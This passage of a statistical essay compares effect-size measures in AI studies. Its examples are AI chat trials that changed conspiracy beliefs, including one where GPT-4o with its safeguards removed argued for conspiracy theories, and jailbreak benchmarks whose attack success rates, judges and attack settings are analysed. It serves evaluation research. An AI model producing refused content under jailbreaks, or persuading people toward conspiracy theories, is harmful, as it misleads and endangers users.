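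Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) updated their archive, *Data from*, in September 2026. The corrected version has 748 participants in the first study, down from 774, and 1,346 in the second, down from 1,553. It includes individual ratings from before and after the conversation, so anyone can use it to calculate the missing SDs.

### Rankings in points and in standard deviations

Two later projects used similar conversations with differently selected people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4o argue for or against it. The table uses their first study, for which they removed the model's safeguards. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran trials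 in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Their participants rated both a theory they had stated in their own words and fixed statements, such as that there was a cover-up.

All the effect sizes below are calculated with the standard deviation from before the conversation. The last column shows that standard deviation, calculated by dividing the shift by the effect size.

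| Trial and belief | Shift towards the AI's side, points | Effect size | Implied baseline SD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 dialogues, first study | 16.8 | 1.15 | 14.6 |
| 2024 dialogues, second study | 12.3 | 0.79 | 15.6 |
| Uncertain participants, AI argues for | 13.6 | 1.19 | 11.4 |
| Uncertain participants, AI argues against | 12.1 | 1.06 | 11.4 |
| Trump, own words | 6.95 | 0.38 | 18.3 |
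| Trump, cover-up | 6.96 | 0.27 | 25.8 |
| Kirk, own words | 7.48 | 0.37 | 20.2 |
| Kirk, cover-up | 7.46 | 0.29 | 25.7 |

The first study of 2024 had the largest shift, at 16.8 points, but the AI that argued for conspiracy theories had the largest effect size, even though it moved people 3.2 points less. Its participants were all near the middle of the scale, so their baseline spread was smaller, which made the effect size larger. In the trial that tested AI arguing both for and against conspiracy theories, the two shifts differed by 1.5 points, which was not significant. A reader who compared only the effect sizes might still conclude that AI is slightly better at spreading conspiracy theories than at debunking them.

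The order can also change within one trial when the outcomes differ. The Trump conversations lowered belief in people's own theories and belief in a cover-up by almost exactly the same number of points, but the effect sizes are 0.38 and 0.27. Belief that there were "hidden or undisclosed factors" fell more, by 7.56 points, but its effect size is 0.30. Participants had to hold conspiratorial views to take part, which probably narrowed the spread of ratings for their own theories more than for the fixed statements.

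Comparisons of persuaders within one trial are safer if all participants answer the same question and share a control group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI models and several classes of human persuader with the same control, a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. Across 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, the AI models changed political attitudes by more percentage points than expert humans did. Dividing every result by the same SD would not change that order. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in the meta-analysis was Claude Sonnet 3.7, so its average of 0.02 is a poor guide to current models.

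Dividing each persuader's effect by the SD of its own audience's opinions could still change the ranking. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a large British study, reports its results in percentage points without SDs, so converting them would require guesswork, but one can calculate how much the SDs would have to differ to reverse the ranking. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) further than a static message from the same model. The message would rank higher only if the SD of opinions were more than 1.41 times as large after the conversation as after the message. For GPT-4.5, the conversation's lead was 3.60 points (52%), so the SD would have to be more than 1.52 times as large.

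The order of the two models is much less certain. Those figures imply that conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 10.1 points and those with GPT-4.5 by about 10.5. If opinions were only about 4% more spread out after talking to GPT-4.5 than after talking to GPT-4o, GPT-4o would have the larger effect size when each shift is divided by the standard deviation of its treated group.

### Did opinions spread out?

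The researchers who ran the 2024 trials put their chatbot on a public website, and *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined visitors' ratings of how certain they were of their theory. Many ratings were between 50 and 100 before the conversation, and that cluster had flattened afterwards. About 61% of visitors became less certain, 17% became more certain, and the rest didn't change. There was no control group, and some visitors were probably joking, so this is weak evidence about the chatbot's effect.

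In the trial with uncertain participants, Costello and colleagues compared the full distributions of belief change, as well as the average shifts, when the AI argued for a theory and when it argued against it. They used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative curves. The gap was 12 percentage points (p = 0.001). When the AI argued against the theory, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points in the direction it argued, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. The researchers had not planned this comparison. The scale may explain part of the result, because participants started at an average of 55 and so had more room to move down than up.

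If the two groups were the same size, the confidence intervals imply that the changes had an SD of about 24 points when the AI argued against the theory and 17 when it argued for it. Dividing the average shifts by these SDs gives paired effects of 0.51 and 0.79. The average shifts were about the same in points, but the effect of arguing for the theory was more consistent.

The test compares changes and doesn't show whether people ended up further apart than they began, though they almost certainly did. When the AI argued against the theory, the SD of the changes was about twice the baseline SD of 11.4. Even if the changes had a perfect negative correlation with people's starting positions, the final SD would have been about 12. If there was no correlation, it would have been about 26, and dividing by this final SD instead of the baseline SD would reduce the effect from 1.06 to 0.46.

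Researchers more often test whether firm believers move further than others. In the Kirk trial, belief fell by a further 0.155 points for each additional point of initial belief, but the Trump trial found no significant relationship. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. Participants with the strongest initial beliefs moved most.

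Opinions in the Kirk trial probably spread out, even though the firmest believers moved furthest, because people who start with the same belief can still end up far apart. Suppose the participants had a baseline SD of 20 and would not have changed without the conversation. The larger falls among firm believers alone would then reduce the SD to 16.9. The overall spread would still grow if the final ratings of people who started with the same belief had an SD above 10.7. The interval for the comparison with a static list of facts implies that this SD was roughly 17 or more, assuming groups of equal size.

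## Jailbreak tests, where the rate fixes the spread

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce content that it would normally refuse. In a jailbreak test, a judge (a person, a word filter or another model) marks each response as safe or unsafe, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that elicit an unsafe response. Some researchers calculate standardized differences from these yes-or-no labels. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), for example, compares seven models with 250 labels each and uses Cohen's d as the effect size.

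With ratings, an intervention can change the average and the spread separately. With a yes-or-no outcome it can't. Score an unsafe response as 1 and a safe one as 0, and let p be the unsafe rate, which is also the average score. Unsafe responses are 1 − p away from the average and safe ones are p away, so the variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

and the SD is √[p(1 − p)]. It is 0.10 at a rate of 1%, 0.30 at 10% and 0.50 at 50%, where it peaks. The baseline and attacked rates therefore determine both spreads, and the log variability ratio adds no information to them.

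### Two attacks with different starting points

Suppose attack A raises unsafe responses from 1% to 6% on one hazard, and attack B raises them from 30% to 45% on another. Besides the usual effect sizes, one can use two measures designed for proportions. Cohen's h is

h = 2 arcsin√p₁ − 2 arcsin√p₀

where p₀ is the baseline rate, p₁ is the attacked rate and the angles are in radians. The formula stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that a given number of attempts measures any rate with about the same precision. The log odds ratio is

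ln{[p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)]}

where the odds are the unsafe share divided by the safe share. (The persuasion meta-analysis multiplied this ratio by a constant to convert compliance to an effect size.)

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw difference, percentage points | 5 | 15 |
| Effect, baseline spread | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Effect, treated spread | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Effect, pooled spread (equal groups) | 0.27 | 0.31 |
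| Cohen's h | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Log odds ratio | 1.84 | 0.65 |

The difference in percentage points shows how much extra harm to expect. In 1,000 attempts, A produces 50 more unsafe responses and B produces 150 more. The log odds ratio shows how much an attack weakens a safeguard relative to its starting strength. A multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by 6.3 and B by 1.9.

Dividing by the baseline spread shows how unusual the attacked results would look if the rate had not changed. In 100 attempts at the baseline rate, the number of unsafe responses has an SD of about 1.0 for A's hazard and 4.6 for B's. A's 5 extra unsafe responses therefore put its count 5.0 SDs above the baseline mean, and B's 15 put its count 3.3 SDs above. Dividing by the treated spread instead shows how unusual the baseline results would look at the attacked rate.

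Cohen's h measures how easy a change is to detect, and the pooled effect size is usually close to it. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, a study would need about 180 attempts per condition for attack A and 160 for attack B. The effects of the two attacks are almost equally easy to detect, although B adds three times as many unsafe responses.

Standardized differences from several studies are hard to combine when the baseline rates differ, as Pustejovsky (2021) explains in *Implications of mean-variance relationships for standardized mean differences*. If an attack multiplies the baseline unsafe rate p₀ by m, its effect in baseline standard deviations is (m − 1)√[p₀/(1 − p₀)]. Doubling the rate therefore gives an effect of 0.10 from a baseline of 1%, but 0.50 from a baseline of 20%. Pustejovsky simulated 60 studies in which the treatment multiplied a proportion by nearly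 the same number each time. True differences between studies accounted for 42% of the variation in the log ratios of the proportions, but 73% in the standardized differences. Most of the true variation in the standardized differences came from the baseline proportion and the number of items in each test.

A baseline rate of zero makes two of the measures unusable. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack, and their judges found no unsafe responses. An attack called DeepInception raised the rate to 30%, according to one judge. The effect size is undefined when divided by the baseline spread, which is zero, and the log odds ratio is infinite. The effect size based on the pooled spread is 0.93, and h is 1.16.

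### Eleven hazards in the MLCommons benchmark

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report a much larger test in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published by an AI benchmarking consortium. They gave eight models with downloadable weights 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. The models answered the plain requests and versions transformed by 11 attacks, and a set of AI judges marked the answers. The attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The researchers call this increase of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap.

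The last four columns below are new calculations from the published rates. The pooled spread gives both conditions equal weight.

| Hazard | Baseline unsafe, % | Attacked unsafe, % | Gap, points | Baseline spread | Pooled spread | h | Log odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 | 1.22 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 2.53 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 1.75 |
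| Non-violent crimes | 8.85 | 20.45 | 11.59 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29 | 16.87 | 9.58 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21 | 14.78 | 9.57 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06 | 22.66 | 8.60 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Defamation | 11.46 | 19.74 | 8.29 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
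| Privacy | 17.71 | 20.60 | 2.89 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06 | 16.05 | 1.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.17 |

The choice of measure changes the order only in the middle of the table. Child sexual exploitation ranks fifth in percentage points, fourth on pooled spread and h, and third on baseline spread and log odds. Intellectual property has a larger gap than defamation in percentage points but a smaller effect on every other measure. These hazards are too close to rank with confidence, because the gaps have standard errors of about 2 points even if every response is independent.

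The measures mostly agree because the hazards with the largest gaps also had low baselines. They disagree in the invented pair because the attack with the larger gap had the higher baseline.

Even so, the order of the top two hazards depends on a few responses. The baseline percentages match counts out of 192 (24 requests to eight models), so the 1.56% rate for violent crimes means three unsafe responses. If there had been six, the effect for violent crimes would have fallen from 1.22 to 0.78 baseline standard deviations. Weapons would then have had the largest effect in percentage points, in pooled standard deviations and on h, while violent crimes would still have had the largest in baseline standard deviations and log odds. This is the same split as between B and A.

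A ranking of hazards by their unsafe rates changes much more. Sexual content drops from the highest rate at baseline to the seventh highest under attack, while intellectual property rises from joint fourth to first. The fall in the unsafe rate for sexual content is smaller than its standard error of about 3 points, so it may be due to chance.

The rates also converge under attack, ranging from 14.78% to 22.66%, compared with 1.56% to 20.31% at baseline. Maple, Yucel and colleagues suggest that hazards with the most refusals at baseline have the most refusal behaviour for an attack to bypass. They also warn that the requests are not a random sample of each hazard, because they kept requests that had drawn unsafe responses from at least two of 12 models in a screening test, and favoured those that most of the models had handled safely.

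The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which, given the overall average, implies an average close to zero for the five larger ones. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. These three rank below the other five on every measure, because all the measures have the same sign as the raw difference. The rest of the order could depend on the measure. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, but with a low enough baseline it could rank above a smaller model on log odds. The benchmark shows each model's two rates only in a chart, so whether this happens is hard to check.

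### Spread across responses, hazards and prompts

The attacks raised the SD of single responses from 0.31 to 0.39. This rise was inevitable because the overall rate moved closer to 50%. But the attacks lowered the SD of the 11 hazard rates from 6.3 percentage points to 2.5, which could not have been predicted from the overall rate alone.

Dividing the overall gap of 7.57 points by the baseline spread across responses gives an effect of 0.24, while dividing it by the baseline spread across hazards gives 1.2. With the spreads under attack, the effects are 0.19 and 3.0. An effect of 3.0 means that the average hazard moved far compared with the differences that remained between hazards, not that the attacks usually succeeded.

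The rate also doesn't determine how much of the spread is between prompts and how much is between repeated attempts at the same prompt. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses 20% of the time. It might always fail on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest, or it might have a 20% chance of failing on each attempt at any prompt. The SD across single attempts is 0.40 in both cases. But if someone tries every prompt ten times, the share of prompts with at least one unsafe response is 20% in the first case and 89% in the second.

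In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues found a change of this kind in real models. They repeatedly sampled responses from two Llama 2 chat models to 100 harmful prompts, using 49 combinations of settings such as temperature. The average success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Many other prompts became less likely to succeed, which kept the average steady.

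### One attempt or many

Two attack success rates may measure different things. Some studies report the share of responses that are unsafe, while others report the share of prompts that produce at least one unsafe response. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%.

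Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreak attacks. One attack had multiple attempts at each prompt and scored 89%, while the other was judged on a single response per prompt and scored 31%. The researchers argue that these figures can't show which attack is more effective, much as comparing one medical treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate can't show which treatment is better.

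The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception with an attack called rewriting on the model Vicuna 7B. DeepInception scored 32% with one response per request, and rewriting scored 64% with up to 25. When both attacks were limited to five responses, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%. The second test also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

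A fair baseline needs the same number of attempts as the attack. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each plain request to Llama 2 once, the strictest judge in that test marked none of the responses as unsafe. When they sent each request 100 times, half of the requests drew at least one response that the same judge marked as unsafe.

### What the judge counts as success

The judge can change the ranking too. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models. One judge counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and an AI judge scored whether the response gave a specific and convincing answer. Attacks in low-resource languages ranked first under the phrase-matching judge, with a 96.0% success rate, and last under the AI judge, with 2.7%. In a sample of 50 responses from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English.

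A judge can also make two equally safe models look different. If a judge catches a share t of unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, the expected measured rate is

tα + f(1 − α)

where α is the true unsafe rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and attack.

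In the MLCommons results, the judges missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones on a set of 859 responses labelled by people. At that false-alarm rate, they would have marked at least 37.9% of the benchmark responses as unsafe, even if every response was safe. They marked only 18.65%, so their false-alarm rate must have been much lower on the benchmark.

A change in false alarms could produce the whole resilience gap. If 5% of responses were truly unsafe both with and without attacks, and the judges caught 83.6% of them, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 7% to 15% would account for the full 7.57 points. False alarms could also explain some of the convergence between hazards, because with a false-alarm rate of about 15%, no measured rate could fall much below that level. Maple, Yucel and colleagues report that responses to attacks are harder to judge than responses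 to plain requests, but they don't give separate error rates for the two conditions.

### One attack, many configurations

Most attacks have settings that researchers must choose, and a single success rate describes only one choice. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, in several configurations. They used the same 100 requests and the same judge for both. These are the results for Mistral 7B, with SDs calculated from the published rates:

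| | PAIR | Bijection learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configurations tested | 9 | 36 |
| Best success rate | 69% | 81% |
| Average success rate | 39.7% | 15.9% |
| SD across configurations, points | 18 | 24 |
| Requests on which any configuration succeeded | 88% | 100% |

Bijection learning's best rate is higher than PAIR's, but its average is lower. The best rate matters for an attacker who already knows which configuration works, and the average matters for one who picks a configuration at random. The last row matters for an attacker who can try them all, although bijection learning had four times as many configurations, which gave it more chances to succeed. On a smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B, PAIR led on all three measures.

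Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose reporting the gap between the best and average success rates as a share of the best rate. A value of 0 would mean that all configurations work equally well. The value is 0.43 for PAIR and 0.80 for bijection learning. Like a standard deviation, this measure depends on which configurations researchers include. Thirty of the 36 bijection configurations had success rates of 28% or lower. Without them, the measure would fall to 0.19, although the best configuration would be the same.

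The MLCommons rate of 18.65% is also an average over attacks. The average unsafe rate was 35.7% for role-play and template attacks and 32.8% for attacks classed as wrappers and schemas. Four other categories had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, slightly above the 11.08% for plain requests.

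## The dispute in meta-analysis over control and pooled spread

*Meta-Analysis of Psychotherapy Outcome Studies* (Smith and Glass, 1977) combined 375 studies whose outcomes, including anxiety, self-esteem and school grades, had no common unit. To put the results on one scale, Smith and Glass divided each difference between treated and untreated averages by the control group's SD, which corresponds to the baseline spread in an AI test. The 833 resulting effect sizes averaged 0.68, meaning that the average client ended up better off than about 75% of untreated people. A later version of the review used the same formula on 475 studies and found an average of 0.85. Glass and Kliegl (1983) defended that version against its critics in *An Apology for Research Integration in the Study of Psychotherapy*.

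### Glass's argument for the control group

In 1976, in the paper that introduced the term "meta-analysis", Gene Glass proposed dividing the difference between averages by the control group's SD. He was concerned with experiments that compare several treatments with one control group. Suppose two therapies both raise an average score from 3 to 5. The SD is 1 in the control group and after the first therapy, but 2.5 after the second. If each therapy group's SD is pooled with that of an equally large control group, the effect sizes are 2.0 and 1.05. Dividing by the control group's SD gives 2.0 for both. In their 1981 textbook, Glass, McGaw and Smith defended the control group's SD because it gives equal averages equal effect sizes.

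This mattered for the main dispute in psychotherapy, over whether behavioural therapies work better than others. Across all the studies, Smith and Glass found a difference of about 0.2 in favour of behavioural therapies. In roughly 50 studies that tested both kinds against the same untreated group, the difference was only 0.07. Within each of those studies, the effects of both therapies are divided by the same standard deviation, so a gap between them on the same outcome reflects their averages and not their spreads.

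The argument supports a shared denominator, but it doesn't have to be the control group's SD. Pooling all three groups in the example would give both therapies an effect size of 1.21. *Standardization and other approaches to meta-analyze differences in means* (Hopkins and Rowlands, 2024) argues for the control group's SD because someone considering a treatment wants to know how far it would move them relative to the differences among untreated people. The treated group's SD is unsuitable for this because the treatment may have changed it. It is usually larger, since people respond differently, but it can be smaller if the treatment pushes everyone towards the end of a scale. Hopkins and Rowlands therefore reject pooling after treatment even when the two sample SDs look similar.

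Smith and Glass could not follow their own rule when a study didn't report averages and SDs, so they calculated the effect size from its test statistics. An ordinary t statistic contains the pooled SD, so an effect size calculated from it also uses the pooled SD, which equals the control group's SD only if the two groups vary equally.

### Hedges's case for pooling

Hedges (1981), in *Distribution Theory for Glass's Estimator of Effect Size and Related Estimators*, replied that Glass's argument depends on sample SDs, which always differ a little by chance. If the true SDs are equal, both sample SDs estimate the same quantity, and pooling them gives the most precise estimate. His model had two groups with equal true variances, so the problem of several treatments did not arise.

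The gain in precision from pooling depends on the size of the effect and the number of scores. By Hedges's formulas, if the true effect is 1 and each group has ten scores, the estimate based on the control group's SD has about 21% more variance than the pooled one, after both are corrected for small-sample bias. With large groups, the extra variance is about 11% for an effect of 1 and 3% for an effect of 0.5.

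The bias is also larger with the control group's SD. The small-sample correction given earlier, 1 − 3/(4N − 9), is for the pooled SD. With the control group's SD, it becomes roughly 1 − 3/(4n₀ − 5). With five people per group, the uncorrected effect is on average about 25% too large with the control group's SD and 11% too large with the pooled SD. Combining more studies of that size doesn't remove this bias, because they all have it.

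The political questionnaire had only four runs per language. Hedges's exact correction reduces GPT-3.5's economic effect from 7.7 to 5.6 baseline SDs and Mistral's from 6.9 to 5.0. It multiplies both effects by the same number, so it cannot change their order.

The choice made little difference in some early reviews. Bangert-Drowns, Kulik and Kulik (1983) calculated effect sizes both ways for 27 studies of coaching for achievement tests, and the two sets correlated at 0.999. Agreement that close is likely only when treatments barely change the spread. In the AI tests described earlier, some interventions more than doubled the spread or cut it by more than half.

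The argument from precision is also weaker for language models, because it is usually easy to add baseline runs. Suppose the raw difference is exactly 2 and the measured baseline SD is 1. With 20 baseline runs, uncertainty about the SD means that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.6. With 200 runs, the range narrows to 1.8 to 2.2, and the effect is still measured in baseline SDs.

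### An effect that depends on the number of runs

With pooling, as the opening example showed, the effect size also depends on how many runs each condition has. These are the results for a raw difference of 2 and SDs of 1 at baseline and 2.5 under treatment:

| Baseline runs | Treated runs | Pooled spread | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 200 | 2.41 | 0.83 |
| 110 | 110 | 1.90 | 1.05 |
| 200 | 20 | 1.21 | 1.66 |

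Every row has the same total number of runs, but the effect doubles from the first row to the last because the evaluator sampled the less variable condition more often. This intervention has a larger effect than Method B from the opening example (1.5) only when treated runs make up less than about 15% of the total.

An evaluator could exploit this, but it can also happen by accident. A team might reuse a large set of old baseline runs, or run an expensive intervention only a few times. Two teams could then publish different effect sizes for the same intervention even if their averages and SDs were identical.

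Aoki (2020) proposed an alternative that weights each group's variance by the size of the other group, as Welch's t-test in effect does. The smaller group's variance therefore counts more, the opposite of pooling. In the example, the effect size is 1.65 with 20 baseline and 200 treated runs, and 0.83 with 200 baseline and 20 treated runs.

### Denominators that ignore group size

Several other denominators do not depend on the number of runs. The table applies four of them to the opening example, in which steering raised warmth from 3 to 5 with method A and from 3 to 4.5 with method B. M₀ is the baseline average. The reference SD of 1.2 and the ratio c = 0.5 are invented.

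| Denominator | Formula | Method A | Method B | What the effect measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average variance | √[(s₀² + s₁²)/2] | 1.05 | 1.50 | How far apart the two sets of scores are, with equal weight for each |
| Geometric mean | √(s₀s₁) | 1.26 | 1.50 | The midpoint, in ratio terms, between the effects on baseline and treated spread |
| External reference | s_ref | 1.67 | 1.25 | The change relative to variation in a chosen outside group |
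| Harmonised spread | c × M₀ | 1.33 | 1.00 | The proportional change in the average, divided by a constant |

Delacre and colleagues prefer the version based on the **average variance**. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, dividing this effect by √2 and looking up the result on the normal curve gives the chance that a random treated score exceeds a random baseline score, even when the SDs differ. This chance is 77% for A and 86% for B in the opening example.

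The average of two unequal sample variances doesn't follow the standard distribution for a single variance, so its sampling behaviour is harder to describe exactly and Hedges's correction is only approximate. Confidence intervals based on that approximation can miss the true value too often, and Bonett (2008) proposed a different interval to improve on them.

**Geometric mean.** Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric standardized mean difference and its application to meta-analysis*, multiply the SDs instead of adding the variances. The general formula for their denominator is

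s₁^w × s₀^(1 − w)

where w is the weight on the treated group. A weight of 0 gives Glass's delta, and the table uses 0.5. They object to Glass's delta because the effect would stay the same if the treated SD rose from 0.01 to 100, which they find unreasonable. Glass would count that as an advantage, since he wanted to keep the treatment's effect on the spread out of the denominator. The two sides disagree about what an effect size should measure, and no simulation can settle that.

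Shi and colleagues ran a million simulations for each setting. They judged their estimator, Cohen's d and Hedges' g by how well each estimated the geometric effect, which only theirs aims to measure, and theirs easily beat the other two when the spreads differed. Their comparison with the average-variance version was fairer because they judged each estimator against its own target. With ten scores per group, the geometric version removed the small-sample bias, while the average-variance version left some of it. That advantage matters little for an AI test with hundreds of independent outputs.

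They also argue that the geometric mean is more robust because an SD ten times too large and one ten times too small change it by the same factor in opposite directions. But this symmetry makes it sensitive to SDs near zero. If one SD shrinks to zero, the average-variance effect rises to at most 1.41 times the effect based on the other SD, while the geometric effect grows without limit. GPT-4o's economic score in Spanish was identical in all four runs, so its SD is zero and its geometric effect is undefined, although its average-variance effect is −0.23.

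A meta-analysis that Shi and colleagues reanalysed shows the problem in human data. It contains 37 comparisons of quality of life, mostly in people with dementia. The following effects are new calculations for two comparisons from one trial, both measured at 26 weeks with 134 treated people and 139 controls:

| | Rating on the QoL-AD scale | Rating by a proxy on the DEMQOL scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
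| Raw difference | 0.67 | 1.84 |
| Control SD | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Treated SD | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Effect, control spread | 5.2 | 46 |
| Effect, treated spread | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Effect, pooled spread | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Effect, geometric mean | 4.3 | 10.6 |

The first comparison has the larger effect when the difference is divided by the treated or pooled SD, and the second has the larger effect when it is divided by the control SD or the geometric mean of the two SDs. An SD of 0.04 is probably a recording error, since another trial's entries for the same proxy questionnaire have SDs between 15 and 29. Dividing by the pooled SD largely hides the error, whereas dividing by the control SD gives an absurd result that would at least prompt someone to check the data. Across all 37 comparisons, switching to the geometric mean raised the estimated variance of the true effects from 1.87 to 2.44.

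An evaluator can also fix the denominator before the test by using the SD of an external reference sample. Dividing the gender-bias results by the SD across people was one example. The intervention and the number of runs can't affect this denominator. If the reference sample is large, nearly all the uncertainty in the effect size comes from the raw difference.

Choosing the reference SD is difficult. In the gender-bias audit, switching from one plausible human SD to another doubled the number of cases in which a model exceeded the human figure. An outside SD is also misleading if it comes from a different version of the questionnaire or from averages over a different number of questions.

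**Harmonised spread.** Jung and Aloe developed a method to check how much a meta-analysis depends on the SDs in its individual studies. They take benchmark values of the coefficient of variation (the SD divided by the average) from the collected studies, such as the quartiles, and recalculate every effect as if all the studies had the same relative spread. This also lets them include studies that reported no SD.

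With the baseline average M₀ as the reference point, the recalculated effect is (M₁ − M₀)/(cM₀), where M₁ is the treated average and c is the benchmark. Method A raises the average by 67% and B by 50%, so the ratio of their effects is 4 to 3 whatever the benchmark. The calculation makes sense only if the scale has a meaningful zero. Relabelling a scale of 1 to 7 as 0 to 6 would lower the baseline average from 3 to 2 and raise A's effect in the table from 1.33 to 2.0, with no change in the model. The calculation would not work on the Political Compass, where scores can be negative or close to zero.

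### The case for raw units

Some statisticians would rather not standardize. John Tukey complained in 1969 about researchers who take so little interest in their variables that they ignore the units. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) objected that standardized coefficients mix an effect with the spread of the population, so the same effect can look different in two populations. Baguley (2009) recommended that psychologists usually report raw differences, partly because unreliable measurement and restricted samples distort standardized ones.

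In a meta-analysis, standardizing can create disagreement between studies that agree, like the two imagined by Jung and Aloe that found the same 10-point difference but had different SDs. *Under my umbrella*, a paper on rating scales and effect sizes, gives a formula for this:

CV_d = √(CV_MD² + CV_s² − 2r × CV_MD × CV_s)

CV is the coefficient of variation across studies, calculated for the standardized effects (d), the raw differences (MD) and the pooled SDs (s). The correlation between the raw differences and the pooled SDs is r. If the raw differences are all the same, CV_MD is zero and all the variation in the standardized effects comes from the SDs.

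The last term in the formula also explains when standardizing helps. Suppose three studies use scales of different lengths and find differences of 2, 3 and 4 points, with SDs of 1, 1.5 and 2. The differences rise in proportion to the SDs, so dividing by the SD gives an effect size of 2.0 in all three studies. In the steering study, dividing by random-direction spread narrowed the gap between models on the card task but widened it on the DOSPERT questionnaire.

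The usual reply to Tukey and the others is that studies using different scales need a common unit. The US Institute of Education Sciences gives the example of pupils in different states who take different achievement tests. Smith and Glass had the same problem. They imagined a senator asking, "What kind of effect does therapy produce—on anything?", a question they could not answer with an average in raw units.

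However, a common unit doesn't make the outcomes equivalent. In the larger psychotherapy review, the average effect was 0.55 on measures that are hard to influence, such as grades and skin response, and 1.19 on measures such as therapists' own ratings. The overall average of 0.85 therefore depends partly on how often researchers used each kind of measure.

Hopkins and Rowlands suggest other common units, such as the percentage of a scale's full range or the smallest difference that matters in practice, if experts can agree on one. A rise of 2 points on a scale of 1 to 7, for example, is 33% of the range. They recommend combining the studies in such units first and then, if necessary, dividing the combined result by the baseline SD of a particular setting. Differences in spread between studies then cannot add disagreement to the combined analysis. But percentages of range may not be comparable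 across questionnaires, because a third of one questionnaire's range may be a much bigger change in behaviour than a third of another's.

### Matching the denominator to the question

The baseline spread is the best choice for measuring a change relative to a model's normal behaviour. Glass, like Hopkins and Rowlands, is right that an intervention should not be able to alter the unit used to measure its effect. This choice requires enough baseline runs to estimate the spread, and a baseline that represents normal behaviour. The persuasion trials that admitted only firm believers had an unusually narrow baseline spread, so the SD of the wider population would be better for a claim about the public. If the baseline barely varies, as with a model at temperature zero, the raw difference is more informative than any effect size based on that spread.

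Both spreads affect how well one can tell treated outputs from untreated ones, and the average variance gives them equal weight. A method that makes some outputs much warmer and others colder separates the two sets less, so its lower effect size is correct for this question. The geometric mean would be misleading here, because converting A's geometric effect of 1.26 to a probability in the same way would give an 81% chance that a steered output scores higher than a baseline one, instead of 77%.

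For a comparison across instruments, the denominators must come from the same reference population. An evaluator comparing a steering method's results on two questionnaires could give both questionnaires to the same set of unsteered models, with the same prompts and sampling settings, and divide each result by the SD across those models on that questionnaire. Using the baseline SD that each study reported would repeat the problem in the persuasion trials, where almost equal shifts in points had different effect sizes. If all results come from the same instrument, raw units avoid the problem.

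Pooling by group size suits the narrower case where data are scarce and there is good reason to expect equal spreads. That expectation is hard to defend when nobody has measured the intervention's effect on the spread. Similar sample SDs from only a few runs are weak evidence that the true SDs are equal, and pooling adds little precision when there are many runs.

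## Antipsychotic trials and the measurement of changed spread

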